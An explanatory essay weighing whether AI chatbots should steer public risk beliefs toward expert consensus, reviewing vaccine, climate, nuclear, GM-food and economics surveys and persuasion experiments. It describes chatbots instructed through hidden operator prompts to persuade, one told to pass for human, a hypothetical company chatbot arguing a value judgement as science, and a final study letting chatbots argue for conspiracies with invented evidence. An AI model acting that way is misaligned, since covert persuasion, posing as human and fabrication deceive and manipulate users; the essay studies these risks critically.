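# Should AI Be Used to Move Public Beliefs About Risk Toward Expert Consensus?

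## What the proposal is and why it is made

AI chatbots can change what people believe about risks. Researchers have had them talk with the public about vaccines, climate change, food and economic policy, and in many of these experiments the chatbot argued for the view that most experts hold. The proposal is to build on this by deliberately using AI to bring public beliefs about risk closer to expert consensus, meaning broad agreement among the researchers who study a question. Health systems and public agencies are already exploring AI tools for vaccine communication, according to *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025).

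Expert consensus in this sense differs from the position of a government or agency. Officials can change a recommendation even when the research behind it hasn't changed. Federal vaccine recommendations had been changing all year when Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans about childhood vaccines.

### Risk beliefs

A risk belief is a person's view of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, or who is exposed to it. Someone can be wrong about one of these and right about the others.

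The public and experts disagree about how likely nuclear accidents are. IPUR's *Nuclear power* (2026), a white paper from a risk institute at the National University of Singapore, reports that survey respondents consistently call them "likely" or "quite likely", while experts put the probability very low. Disagreement can also involve severity. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 17% of American adults think getting the measles vaccine is definitely or probably more dangerous than catching measles, though people ordinarily use "dangerous" to cover both likelihood and severity.

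Beliefs about exposure are awkward to correct because an AI system would need to know a good deal about the person holding them. In the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), 58% of Americans expected global warming to do at least moderate harm to people in the United States, but only 45% expected it to do that much harm to themselves. Some of those who expect less harm to themselves are presumably right, since a retiree living inland has less to fear from rising seas than a family on the coast.

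Opinions about policy are easy to confuse with beliefs about risk. Pew Research Center found that 59% of Americans favoured more nuclear power in 2025, up 16 points from 2020. The increase does not necessarily mean that people have come to see reactors as safer, since a person can consider a technology risky and still want more of it because the alternatives look worse.

### How far the public and experts differ

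The clearest comparison of public and expert views on nuclear risk comes from France. In November 2021 the national radiation protection institute, IRSN, surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 people and its own staff at the same time. *The Perception of Science, Risk and Nuclear Energy* (Gilli, Bull and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28% of the public rated the risk from nuclear power plants as low or very low, against 65% of the staff who responded. For radioactive waste the figures were 20% and 62%. About a third of the staff who responded therefore did not rate the risk from the plants as low. Only about a third of the staff took part, and people who choose to work at such an institute may differ from the public in ways other than knowledge.

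The gap between scientists and the public on genetically modified food is old and wide. Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (2015) found that 88% of scientists belonging to the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought such food safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. The scientists came from every discipline, so the 88% reflects general scientific opinion more than the judgement of people who study food safety. Eleven years later, public opinion has hardly changed. Balagtas, Hubbell and colleagues (2026) found in *Consumer Food Insights*, a monthly survey of American shoppers, that 39% of non-retired adults and 33% of retirees agreed that genetically modified food is safe. In the same survey, 31% of non-retirees and 24% of retirees agreed that food containing deoxyribonucleic acid is unsafe,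 although this is DNA, which is in practically everything people eat. Some of the distrust that surveys record is therefore probably a reaction to an unfamiliar technical term rather than a settled belief about harm.

On climate change, the public is less alarmed than the experts. In April 2026, the Yale and George Mason researchers found that 59% of Americans attributed global warming mostly to human activity; they cite a study that puts the figure among climate scientists as high as 98%. A belief about what causes the warming is not strictly a belief about risk, but it determines what a person thinks would reduce the harm. A Pew poll taken a month earlier found only 48% naming human activity, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). The eleven-point difference between two national polls taken so close together probably comes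 from wording, and it is a reason not to treat any of these gaps as exact.

Experts also worry more than the public about some risks besides climate change. *The influence of new information that contradicts common knowledge about earthquake preparedness* cites studies in which the US public was more optimistic than experts about the probability of an earthquake. Moving people toward the experts' views would therefore mean making them more worried about some risks and less worried about others.

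Childhood vaccines have the smallest gap of the four. In KFF's May 2026 survey, 81% of adults were very or somewhat confident that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is safe for children, and 53% were very confident. In Pew's 2025 survey, 63% were highly confident that childhood vaccines work, but only 53% were highly confident in their safety testing and 51% in the schedule for giving them.

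### More doubt than conviction

KFF also presented the same 2,480 adults with four false claims about vaccines and let them choose among four answers. The percentages were as follows.

| Claim | Definitely true | Probably true | Probably false | Definitely false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism in children | 4 | 22 | 39 | 33 |
| The measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles | 3 | 14 | 38 | 44 |
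| COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus | 8 | 19 | 34 | 39 |
| mRNA vaccines can change your DNA | 4 | 20 | 43 | 31 |

Fewer than one in ten adults firmly believe any of the claims, while more than half say each is "probably" true or false. KFF's headline in July 2026 was that more people are uncertain about vaccine myths than definitely believe them. KFF calls the uncertain group the "malleable middle".

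The finding matters to the proposal because it shows that most people who hold a mistaken view, whom an AI would be trying to persuade, hold it loosely. But many people in the middle aren't mistaken. On autism, the middle is 61% of respondents, and 39 of those 61 points are people who already lean the experts' way, so moving them toward consensus would only make them surer. Calling the middle "malleable" is also a guess about how these people would respond to argument. KFF reports that the middle has stayed about the same size for years, and the shifts in opinion have gone in both directions. The share who called the claim about COVID-19 deaths definitely false fell from 47% in 2023 to 39%, while the share who said the same of the DNA claim rose from 24% to 31% in a year.

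Parents' uncertainty about these claims can affect whether their children are vaccinated. Among parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended vaccine for a child, 57% thought the autism claim was definitely or probably true, compared with 30% of parents who had kept to the schedule. Yet 45% of the parents who skipped or delayed were in a "mixed middle", accepting some of the four claims, rejecting others and answering "probably" to at least half.

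### Why a chatbot differs from a leaflet

The proposal concerns large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A developer trains an LLM on huge amounts of text to predict, piece by piece, how text is likely to continue, then trains it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Anyone who builds a service on the model can add standing instructions that users don't normally see, and a few sentences of these are enough to make a general assistant argue for a particular position.

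A chatbot can address each person's concerns, whereas a leaflet gives every reader the same text. In a trial by Sehgal and colleagues on the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, some parents read about 600 words of official material. Others spent at least three minutes with a chatbot that had been given each parent's main reason for not having vaccinated and could start there. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that a conversation keeps people engaged, responds to the concern they raise and fits the argument to what they already think. A good doctor does this too, but doctors have little time, and another chatbot conversation costs almost nothing.

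Getting people to talk to a chatbot costs money. Chen and colleagues estimated that political persuasion by chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. Tailoring does not guarantee a better result. The HPV chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate more than no message did, but no more than the leaflets did, and its effect had gone within 45 days.

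### Four ways AI can affect a belief

People who argue about "using AI" to change beliefs often have different uses in mind. Suppose a mother in Pennsylvania has heard that the measles vaccine causes autism, and her son is about to turn one, the age at which US guidance calls for a first dose. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that her state had more than 1,000 measles cases by early October 2026, the most in the country.

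She might simply ask a chatbot whether it does. This is answering: the AI replies to a question she chose to put. Ross describes an informal test in which staff at CHIBE, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked ChatGPT this very thing and got the reply that the best available evidence shows no such effect. (Adults who consult AI about health every week are nonetheless likelier than non-users to lean toward the autism claim, 35% against 20% in KFF's survey. Replies like the one Ross reports make it doubtful that chatbots are planting the idea. People who already distrust doctors may be turning to chatbots instead.)

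Or she asks for help with an email telling the nursery that her son will have the vaccine late because of the autism risk. The chatbot writes the email and adds that the risk is not real. This is correcting, because she had not asked about the evidence. CHIBE's staff got a similar response when they asked ChatGPT what to tell a doctor in support of a decision not to vaccinate. It suggested bringing the child's medical history and offered to go through the evidence behind each worry.

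A chatbot built to persuade is instructed to change someone's mind. If a clinic's chatbot aims to get a mother to vaccinate her son, every reply serves that aim, including the sympathetic ones. The HPV chatbot worked this way. Such a chatbot may use the same facts as one that only answers questions, but it has failed if the mother understands the evidence and still says no, even though a chatbot built to answer her would have done its job.

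AI can also influence her without talking to her, by arranging, which means altering what people see. A ranking system might place a hospital's page above a forum of worried parents in her search results, or keep certain posts out of her feed. She reads what is left and cannot tell what she missed.

Real exchanges do not always fit only one of these categories. When CHIBE's staff asked for the key papers on the health risks of the MMR vaccine, ChatGPT said it would separate papers on real adverse effects from those that later work had contradicted, and then listed none. The answer appears to include some correction, but its effect on a parent who relied on it would be closer to arranging, because the parent would see neither the papers on real adverse effects nor the discredited ones.

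Each of the four can also have a different party behind it, though the mother might see identical sentences in every case. The instruction may come from a user. The mother could ask a chatbot to argue her out of her fears, or her sister could ask it for ways to win her over. CHIBE's staff made the second kind of request on behalf of an imagined relative and received five strategies, one of which was to picture how she would feel if an unvaccinated child fell seriously ill. The instruction may also come from the company that makes the model, whose choices then reach every customer at once. A health agency can commission its own chatbot, and a government can order all the chatbots in a country to correct a particular claim.

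### The argument and what it assumes

Supporters of the proposal argue that people act on what they believe about risk, and that when a belief is false, some of them or their children die as a result. The HPV vaccine prevents about 90% of the cancers that the virus causes, as Sehgal and colleagues note, yet only around 60% of American adolescents have had it. The researchers who study a risk usually know more about it than anyone else, and AI can now respond to each person's own doubts at any hour. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested chatbots against campaign advertisements and found that AI can be a powerful alternative to them. Supporters therefore argue that leaving AI unused means accepting preventable deaths.

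The argument is strongest for vaccines. It is weaker for genetically modified food, because someone who avoids it for no good reason mostly just pays a little more for groceries. Even for vaccines, the argument rests on several premises that need testing.

The proposal assumes that beliefs drive behaviour. KFF's figures on parents fit that, but they would look much the same if some parents skipped a vaccine for other reasons and came to believe the myth afterwards. In the HPV trial, neither the leaflets nor the chatbots increased the number of children whose parents reported vaccinating them. The proposal also assumes that people who disagree with experts are mistaken. *Untangling Trustworthiness and Uncertainty in Science* recounts how risk communication specialists once took that view and treated the difference as a deficiency to repair, although laypeople were often considering other things,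 such as how dreadful a harm would be and whether the people vouching for safety were credible. Finally, the proposal assumes that an AI can tell what the consensus is, and that the consensus is right often enough to be worth spreading, although medicine has had to abandon some of its own consensus positions.

The remaining premises are moral and political. Saving lives may not by itself entitle anyone to try to change the beliefs of people who never asked for help, a worry philosophers discuss as epistemic paternalism. The proposal also depends on whoever instructs the chatbot being trustworthy and finding out quickly when they are wrong, because the chatbot would argue just as fluently for a mistake.

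## When differing from the experts is a mistake

Two people can agree on every number about a nuclear plant and still disagree about whether its risk is "low", because they differ on how small a risk must be to count as low. In the French survey of 2021, the radiation institute's staff were far more likely than the public to call the risk from nuclear plants low. Some of that difference surely comes from members of the public overestimating the chance of an accident, and only that part is an error of fact. The survey can't show how large that part is.

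### What people count as risk

*Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reviews studies in which people rated the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to pesticides. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest, and so did college students. Specialists in risk assessment ranked it twentieth. The specialists' ratings closely followed estimates of how many people each hazard kills in a year. Lay people's ratings followed those estimates much less closely. But when researchers asked lay people to estimate yearly deaths, their answers roughly resembled the technical figures, so ignorance of the death toll explains only part of the difference between their ratings and the specialists'.

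Lay people rated a hazard as riskier if it filled them with dread, if it was unfamiliar, if those exposed had no choice, or if it could kill many people at once. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst on all of these. X-rays also involve radiation, but people saw them as more familiar, more voluntary and less catastrophic. The researchers could predict the overall risk ratings of the students and the League members almost perfectly from ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to be fatal, together with people's own estimates of deaths.

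Slovic saw wisdom as well as error in these judgements, but the ratings alone don't show which is which. A person may call reactors risky because a disaster there would be especially terrible, or dread them because she wrongly thinks disasters are likely.

Some public judgements look more like plain error. In *Risk Perceptions*, Bostrom describes a 1987 study in which experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and worried most about chemical waste and water pollution. Radon is a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. Slovic's findings suggest that it would cause little alarm, because no company imposes it on anyone and there is no disaster to picture. But it is hard to think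 of a value that would justify ignoring it, and most householders probably just hadn't heard how many people it kills.

### Blunders or values

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks much public fear is mistaken in this way. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he blamed mental shortcuts such as judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which makes murders and tornadoes seem more common than they are and diabetes less common. He wrote that democratic governments should respond to "people's values, not to their blunders". He wanted to give more authority over risk regulation to experts whom politicians can't easily pressure, and to have them compare the costs and benefits of each rule.

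Sunstein's experts would take values into account. Cost-benefit analysts put a price on a small risk of death by looking, for example, at how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. It is doubtful that a price based on risks workers accepted also applies to the risk from a factory that someone else builds next door. Analysts also ask people what they would pay to avoid a risk, and some people refuse to answer or name an absurd sum. Analysts usually discard those responses, although many of the people who give them are objecting to pricing the harm at all.

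The best-known attack on Sunstein's view came from the Yale law professor Dan Kahan, with Slovic and two other researchers. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), a review of Sunstein's book that the *Harvard Law Review* published the following year, they argued that he had missed "cultural cognition", people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit and reinforce their picture of a good society. Someone who admires free markets and established authority tends to see industry as safe, while someone who resents inequality tends to see it as dangerous.

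Cultural cognition explains, as mental shortcuts don't, why Americans who doubt climate change are also more likely to think nuclear power is safe. They disagree with most experts about climate change but agree with them about nuclear power, and if they simply reasoned worse than their opponents, they should be wrong about both. Kahan and colleagues concluded that the fears Sunstein called irrational express cultural values, and that handing decisions to experts separates the law from people's views about the kind of society they want. They also thought this separation might be a defence of Sunstein's scheme, since it could keep the law out of divisive fights over whose way of life it endorses.

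In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality, the limits of time, attention and reasoning that make people rely on shortcuts. People pick up beliefs, including false ones, from those around them. He argued that officials who ignore citizens' factual errors are not being undemocratic, as they would be if they ignored citizens' values.

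Kahan has the better evidence on where the errors come from. He and his colleagues gave people a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream and asked whether the cream worked. The calculation was tricky enough that fewer than half got it right, and people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. Other participants got a table about whether a gun-control law had reduced crime. For them, skill with numbers helped a great deal when the correct answer suited their politics and hardly at all when it didn't.

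In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?*, Kahan looked back on the dispute and reported that the people most inclined to careful reasoning were also the most divided over climate change, fracking and the carrying of concealed guns. He thinks this makes sense for each of them, because one person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, while the wrong opinion can lose that person friends. But it is bad for everyone else, because citizens who all reason this way are slow to agree on real dangers.

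Sunstein is more convincing than his critics about what follows, because a false belief about gun laws is still false even if a clever person reached it out of loyalty. His critics nearly conceded this. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) still held that a commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing public perceptions as products of bounded rationality. But they added that if they had seemed to demand respect for every culturally grounded belief, however wrong, "we overstated our position". Their criticism still applies to experts who override a value while thinking they are only correcting a fact.

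Some risks also don't provoke cultural conflict. In work published in 2015, Kahan found none in the United States over the MMR vaccine or genetically modified food, and people who knew more science were more likely to agree with the experts on both. That pattern fits well with the explanation that people disagreed with the experts because they knew less. However, the finding predates the COVID-19 pandemic, and the MMR vaccine may have become more political since.

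### Two activities with equal expected deaths

Suppose 20,000 people in a region go rock climbing, and on average one of them dies each year. Another 20,000 live around a depot that stores toxic gas. Engineers estimate a one in a thousand chance of a major leak each year, and a leak would kill about 1,000 residents. Both groups therefore have one expected death a year (the chance of an accident multiplied by the number it would kill), and each person's average risk is one in 20,000 a year. Over fifty years, about fifty climbers will die, mostly one at a time, while the residents have roughly a 95% chance of no deaths from a leak and a 5% chance of a disaster that kills about a thousand of them.

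A woman who lives near the depot says it is far more dangerous than climbing. If she believes a leak is likely within ten years, she disagrees with the engineers about a measurable fact, and their consensus can settle the matter if it is reliable. An AI that explained the estimate to her would be correcting a mistake. It should also tell her that the depot's figure is less certain than the climbers'. Climbing deaths can be counted directly, but fifty years without a leak at the depot would be unsurprising whether the true chance of one were one in 500 or one in 10,000, so the engineers have to rely on models and on accidents at similar sites.

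She may instead accept the estimate and still think the depot worse. Climbers choose their risk and enjoy the climbing, whereas she bears a risk that mostly profits someone else. A leak would also kill whole families together, and the town might never recover. None of this contradicts the engineers, though they can still argue with her. If the same money would prevent five times as many deaths among climbers as around the depot, spending it on the depot means more people die, and she ought to face that. An economist can work out how many extra deaths her preference would lead to. But knowing how gas spreads doesn't make anyone a better judge than she is of whether respecting consent justifies them. If every engineer thought the depot acceptable, their agreement would show that engineers share a view about acceptable risk, and Kahan and Slovic argue that cultural worldviews influence expert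 assessments too.

Or she may not trust the company that runs the depot. The one-in-a-thousand estimate assumes that somebody maintains the valves and that the inspectors are honest. MacGillivray and Pidgeon (2017) trace public scepticism about regulators partly to past failures such as thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and BSE, or mad cow disease. Slovic, in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argues that distrust, rather than public ignorance or irrationality, is central to conflicts over how society manages risk. In a 2025 Pew survey, more Americans were highly confident in the effectiveness of childhood vaccines than in their safety testing, and distrust may be part of the reason.

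Her distrust includes factual claims, such as that the company skips inspections. An auditor could check that claim, and neighbours who watch the gates may know things the engineers don't. Toxicologists' agreement about what the gas does to the lungs is irrelevant to it. An AI wouldn't help by repeating the engineers' estimate, because the estimate depends on the good conduct of people she distrusts. Even if the company has been honest in the past, she still has to decide how much to risk on it behaving well in future.

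### From "one in a million" to "safe"

"The risk is one in a million" is a factual statement once the speaker specifies whether it means per year or per lifetime, and for whom. According to the economics website Econlib, the figure became a standard because the US Food and Drug Administration was looking for a number that was practically zero. The risk is small, about the same as each person's chance of dying in any given hour. Yet people who accept the number can disagree about how to use it. Regulators have applied it to an imaginary person who lives within two hundred metres of a polluting plant for seventy years. John Graham, who directed Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis, objected that nobody had seriously proposed such a strict limit for such a person.

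Saying "It is safe" adds the judgement that the risk is small enough to accept. Whether it is depends on what people get in return, what else they could do, and who bears the risk. A one-in-a-million lifetime risk of death would mean about 340 deaths among some 340 million Americans. A person might reasonably accept that risk from a vaccine that prevents many more deaths, but refuse it from a food colouring. The added judgement is easy to overlook because most of the time everybody shares it, as when someone calls tap water safe.

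Suppose a food company instructs a chatbot to persuade customers that its colouring is safe. A mother tells the chatbot that she believes the one-in-a-million figure but would rather not expose her son to any extra risk for brighter sweets. The chatbot keeps arguing, as instructed. It might tell her that the drive to school is riskier, or that most toxicologists give the sweets to their own children. The comparison with the drive could fairly change her mind. But she hasn't misunderstood anything, and the chatbot would appear to be correcting her science while arguing for the company's view that brighter sweets are worth the risk.

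Most of the argument for using AI on vaccine myths still holds given this distinction. The four false claims KFF tested are all about what vaccines do or how many people they have harmed, and an AI can argue against each using only what research can establish. Telling a parent "You should vaccinate your son on schedule" also requires a judgement about how to weigh the vaccine's very small risk to him against the disease's larger risk to him and the children around him. Many parents would find that judgement easy, but a chatbot that recommends the vaccine should still make clear which part of its answer is evidence and which is recommendation.

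### When a value rests on a false belief

Someone on Sunstein's side could object that this separates facts from values too neatly, because factual errors shape what people care about. Psychologists have found that telling people a technology is very risky also makes them rate its benefits lower, even when they learn nothing about the benefits. The woman near the depot may resent it so strongly because she once read, falsely, that such depots leak all the time. That story may also be much of the reason she now calls the depot a matter of consent.

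The objection is right that some people's positions depend on factual mistakes, but nobody can safely assume in advance that a particular person's does. The way to find out is to correct the mistake and see what the person still thinks. Cohen and colleagues found in 2007 that reducing bias in how opposed groups assessed the facts also brought their policy preferences closer together. Kahan and colleagues therefore went too far in expecting many people to keep their policy preferences even after learning that their beliefs were wrong, because they would think their cultural commitments justified those preferences anyway.

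A chatbot instructed not to persuade people could help here in a way that a cost-benefit analysis can't. It could explain the engineers' estimate to the woman, answer her questions, and ask whether she would still want the depot moved if she believed the figure. If she says no, her objection depended on the mistake. If she says yes, she probably disagrees about how to weigh the harm or whom to trust, and the chatbot can ask which.

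Her answer would still be open to criticism. A factory owner might accept that his emissions are poisoning the neighbours and keep opposing any limit on them. His view is a bad one, even though he has the facts right. But anyone who argues with him has to argue about what he owes his neighbours, and toxicologists have no special authority on that.

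## How far conversations with AI change beliefs

Attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories had mostly failed before Costello, Pennycook and Rand published *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* in 2024. They reported that a short conversation with an LLM could substantially reduce a person's belief in a conspiracy theory, and that the change lasted. Many later experiments on AI and mistaken beliefs have copied their method. A participant describes a belief and rates how strongly they hold it, exchanges a few messages with a chatbot instructed to change that belief, and then rates it again. A control group talks with the chatbot about an unrelated topic, which shows how much ratings change without persuasion.

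The method can work even when few facts are available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) used it within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants rated their belief in their own theory about the event from 0 to 100. Belief fell about 7 points more among people who discussed the theory with the chatbot than among those who discussed something else, and about 6 points more than among people who read a list of the known facts. Almost nothing was public about the man who shot at Trump, so in those conversations the chatbot relied less on evidence than it does with older theories, and more on urging caution. That was sensible advice, but it also means a chatbot can lower a belief without much evidence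 against it.

### Arguing for the economists

The experiment closest to the proposal is about economics. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told ChatGPT to persuade people of the consensus view among academic economists. They first showed 2,414 Americans six pairs of statements, each with a common misconception and the view most economists hold. One pair was about whether rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing, and another was about whether an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. The rest were about trade deficits, tax cuts, buying American and government budgets. Participants picked the statement closer to their own view and rated their agreement with it from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). Of the participants, 93% agreed at least moderately with at least one misconception.

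The final sample of 2,144 people then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, about a misconception they held. The model was instructed to choose its arguments, tone and style to be as persuasive as possible, but never to make up evidence. It was also instructed to try to pass for human, although the participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT.

Before the conversation, DiGiuseppe and Robison randomly split the participants into four groups, three of which read something about bias in AI. In the group that read nothing, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on the 0 to 4 scale. Of that group, 34.4% reversed their view, meaning they either dropped to no agreement or switched to the economists' statement. The chatbot persuaded Democrats and Republicans alike.

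These two figures probably overstate the chatbot's effect somewhat. All four groups had the conversation, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Participants were also selected because they had agreed with a misconception a few minutes earlier. Some of them will have answered carelessly or agreed more than they usually would, so simply asking them again would have lowered the average. The fall of 1.20 is too large for this to explain all of it. But the researchers measured it immediately after the conversation and did not follow people up, so it may have been short-lived.

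The results on bias warnings are firmer because the warnings were assigned at random. A general caution that AI systems can be biased made no detectable difference. Two other groups read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. One of these groups read a stronger version, which added facts about Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Republicans read that he had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. After the stronger warning, agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28% less than with no warning, and 22.1% of people reversed their view. The weaker warning cut the effect by 23%.

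People who had read the stronger warning wrote more than the others and argued back more, and afterwards they were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. If a government used chatbots to spread expert views, its opponents would issue warnings like this, and could do so without lying, since the details about Altman were true. Even so, more than a fifth of the people who had just read that the chatbot favoured the other side changed their minds.

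The change in beliefs was not only a correction of errors, because one of the six "misconceptions" was partly an opinion about what governments ought to do. This was the belief that the federal government should cut its spending when it is in financial difficulty, as a household must. A person could believe this while knowing everything economists know about deficits.

### Climate change and genetically modified food

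Experiments on climate change suggest that answering a person's own doubts changes their views more than telling them that scientists agree. Czarnek, Orchinik and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, asked people for their main reservation about climate change, and 1,947 gave one. One group then discussed it with an LLM that had the goal of addressing it. A second group talked about an irrelevant topic, and a third did the same and then read about the scientific consensus. The conversation about people's reservations weakened them, while the consensus message had no significant effect on them. Both made people's general attitudes more favourable to climate action, but the conversation had a larger effect. The conversation also changed Republicans' views, though less than those of Democrats or independents.

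The most common reservation, at 15%, was that climate change has natural causes, which contradicts the experts. The next most common were feeling overwhelmed by the problem, at 10%, and worry about the economic consequences of climate policies, at 8%. People can have either of these two reservations without being mistaken about the climate, so part of the chatbot's effect came from encouragement or political argument.

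In the study by Czarnek and colleagues, roughly 35% to 40% of the effect remained after a month. Hornsey and colleagues (2025) found a less durable effect in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism*. Conversations with ChatGPT reduced scepticism about climate change, but the effect had disappeared after two weeks, according to Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*. One possible reason for the difference is that Hornsey and colleagues measured general scepticism, while Czarnek and colleagues measured a specific doubt that the chatbot had answered directly. People may remember the answer to their own question for longer than a general case for worrying.

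Remshard and colleagues designed a study to be closer to ordinary use. They recruited 1,201 people who were already concerned about the climate. Some of them asked a chatbot which personal actions cut emissions most, without knowing that they would be tested afterwards. People who used a chatbot supplied with climate data ranked the actions slightly better than people who had done nothing, but not significantly better than people who had searched the web. An ordinary chatbot without the data hardly helped.

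The chatbot with climate data did more than web search to make people intend to take the actions that matter most. But better knowledge of the actions didn't explain the difference, so it seems the chatbot didn't change people's plans by correcting their beliefs.

In *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI* (Xi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), 813 people in China discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot built on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese LLM. On a seven-point scale, their average attitude to the food rose from 3.77 to 4.62, and their willingness to buy, eat and share it rose from 3.59 to 4.61. As in the economics experiment, there was no comparison group that didn't discuss the topic, and no follow-up survey. The sample was also unusual, since 94% had some college education and 87% lived in towns or cities.

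The attitude score averaged answers to four statements: that the food is safe for the body, has economic value, does not damage the environment, and is ethically acceptable. The last is a value judgement, and the average doesn't show how much of the rise came from it.

Xi and colleagues also tested whether it helps to give the chatbot information about the person. Telling it both a participant's demographic details and their existing views on the risks added about 0.2 points to the change in attitude, while telling it only one of these had no detectable added effect. So a chatbot seems to gain little from being told about a person in advance, though it can still respond to whatever they bring up.

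### Vaccines

Sehgal and colleagues ran a trial comparing an HPV vaccine chatbot with official written material that parents actually read. The 1,297 parents lived in the United States, Canada and Britain, and each had a child who had not had the vaccine, as far as the parent knew. They initially rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at an average of 27 on a scale from 0 to 100.

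Compared with no message, the official material raised this by 0.53 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers were spread. The chatbot raised it by 0.48 when it wrote in its usual style, and by 0.33 when the researchers limited it to three conversational sentences per message. The gap between 0.53 and 0.48 is too small to be meaningful. But the official material's effect lasted longer than the chatbot's, and a modest effect remained after 45 days.

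The trial may have favored the official page by keeping it on screen for at least three minutes, since few parents would read it for that long at home. Neil Sehgal, the trial's first author, made a similar point in a comment quoted in TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* and added that chatbots are more interactive. But some parents gave up on the chatbot too. Of the 648 assigned to it, 72 started the session but never answered the main question, compared with 20 of the 649 other parents.

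Conversations with AI are sometimes more persuasive than written text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on political opinions with 76,977 British adults, the largest study of AI persuasion so far. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and 36% to 42% of their effect remained after a month. But a 200-word message is a weak comparison. A health agency deciding whether to pay for a chatbot needs to know whether it would be more persuasive than the best leaflet the agency could write, and the chatbot tested on HPV was not.

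A larger trial in China had the opposite pattern of results. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomly assigned 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province. Parents of girls in half the classes could use a vaccine chatbot for two weeks, while the other parents got only the usual local vaccine promotion. Of the 2,671 parents in the final analysis, 7.1% of those offered the chatbot had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the rest. Most of these were bookings, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other group had received the vaccine by then.

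Yet the chatbot did not make parents more willing to vaccinate. Willingness fell in both groups, from 74% to 71% among parents offered the chatbot and from 72% to 68% among the rest, and confidence in the vaccine did not differ significantly between the groups either. Knowledge improved a little, by 0.7 points on a ten-point test. Vaccinations and bookings therefore rose in China without a rise in willingness, whereas the trial by Sehgal and colleagues raised parents' intentions but not vaccinations.

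A likely explanation is that most of the Chinese parents were already willing to have their children vaccinated but hadn't got round to it. They asked most often about safety, but also about age limits, cost, where to get the vaccine and how to book it. Nearly half of those offered the chatbot went on to consult a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. If that explanation is right, the chatbot helped mostly by answering practical questions, and a persuasive one might have added little. That would also weaken the argument that AI should save lives by changing beliefs, because the chatbot got results even though parents' willingness and confidence barely changed.

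Outside the trials, KFF found that people who asked chatbots about health every week were more likely to lean towards the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The link remained when KFF controlled for age, race, education and political party.

That adjustment can't show that the chatbots are responsible, because it removes only the differences KFF allowed for. Adults without a health care provider they trust are also more likely to believe vaccine myths. For example, 46% of them believe that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of adults who have such a provider. Some of them may ask a chatbot because they have nobody else to ask. Others may have picked up the myth on social media, which is even more strongly linked to belief in the autism claim. KFF also asked about habits and beliefs at the same time, so the poll can't show which came first, and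 KFF didn't record what the chatbots said.

To find out, researchers could randomly assign people either to take their health questions to an ordinary chatbot for several months or to avoid doing so. The two HPV trials were randomized, but they tested chatbots designed to promote or explain a vaccine, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a worried parent asks a general chatbot leading questions.

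### Whether the method favours the truth

Letting chatbots argue with people would be much less worrying if people moved only towards true beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The chatbot was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

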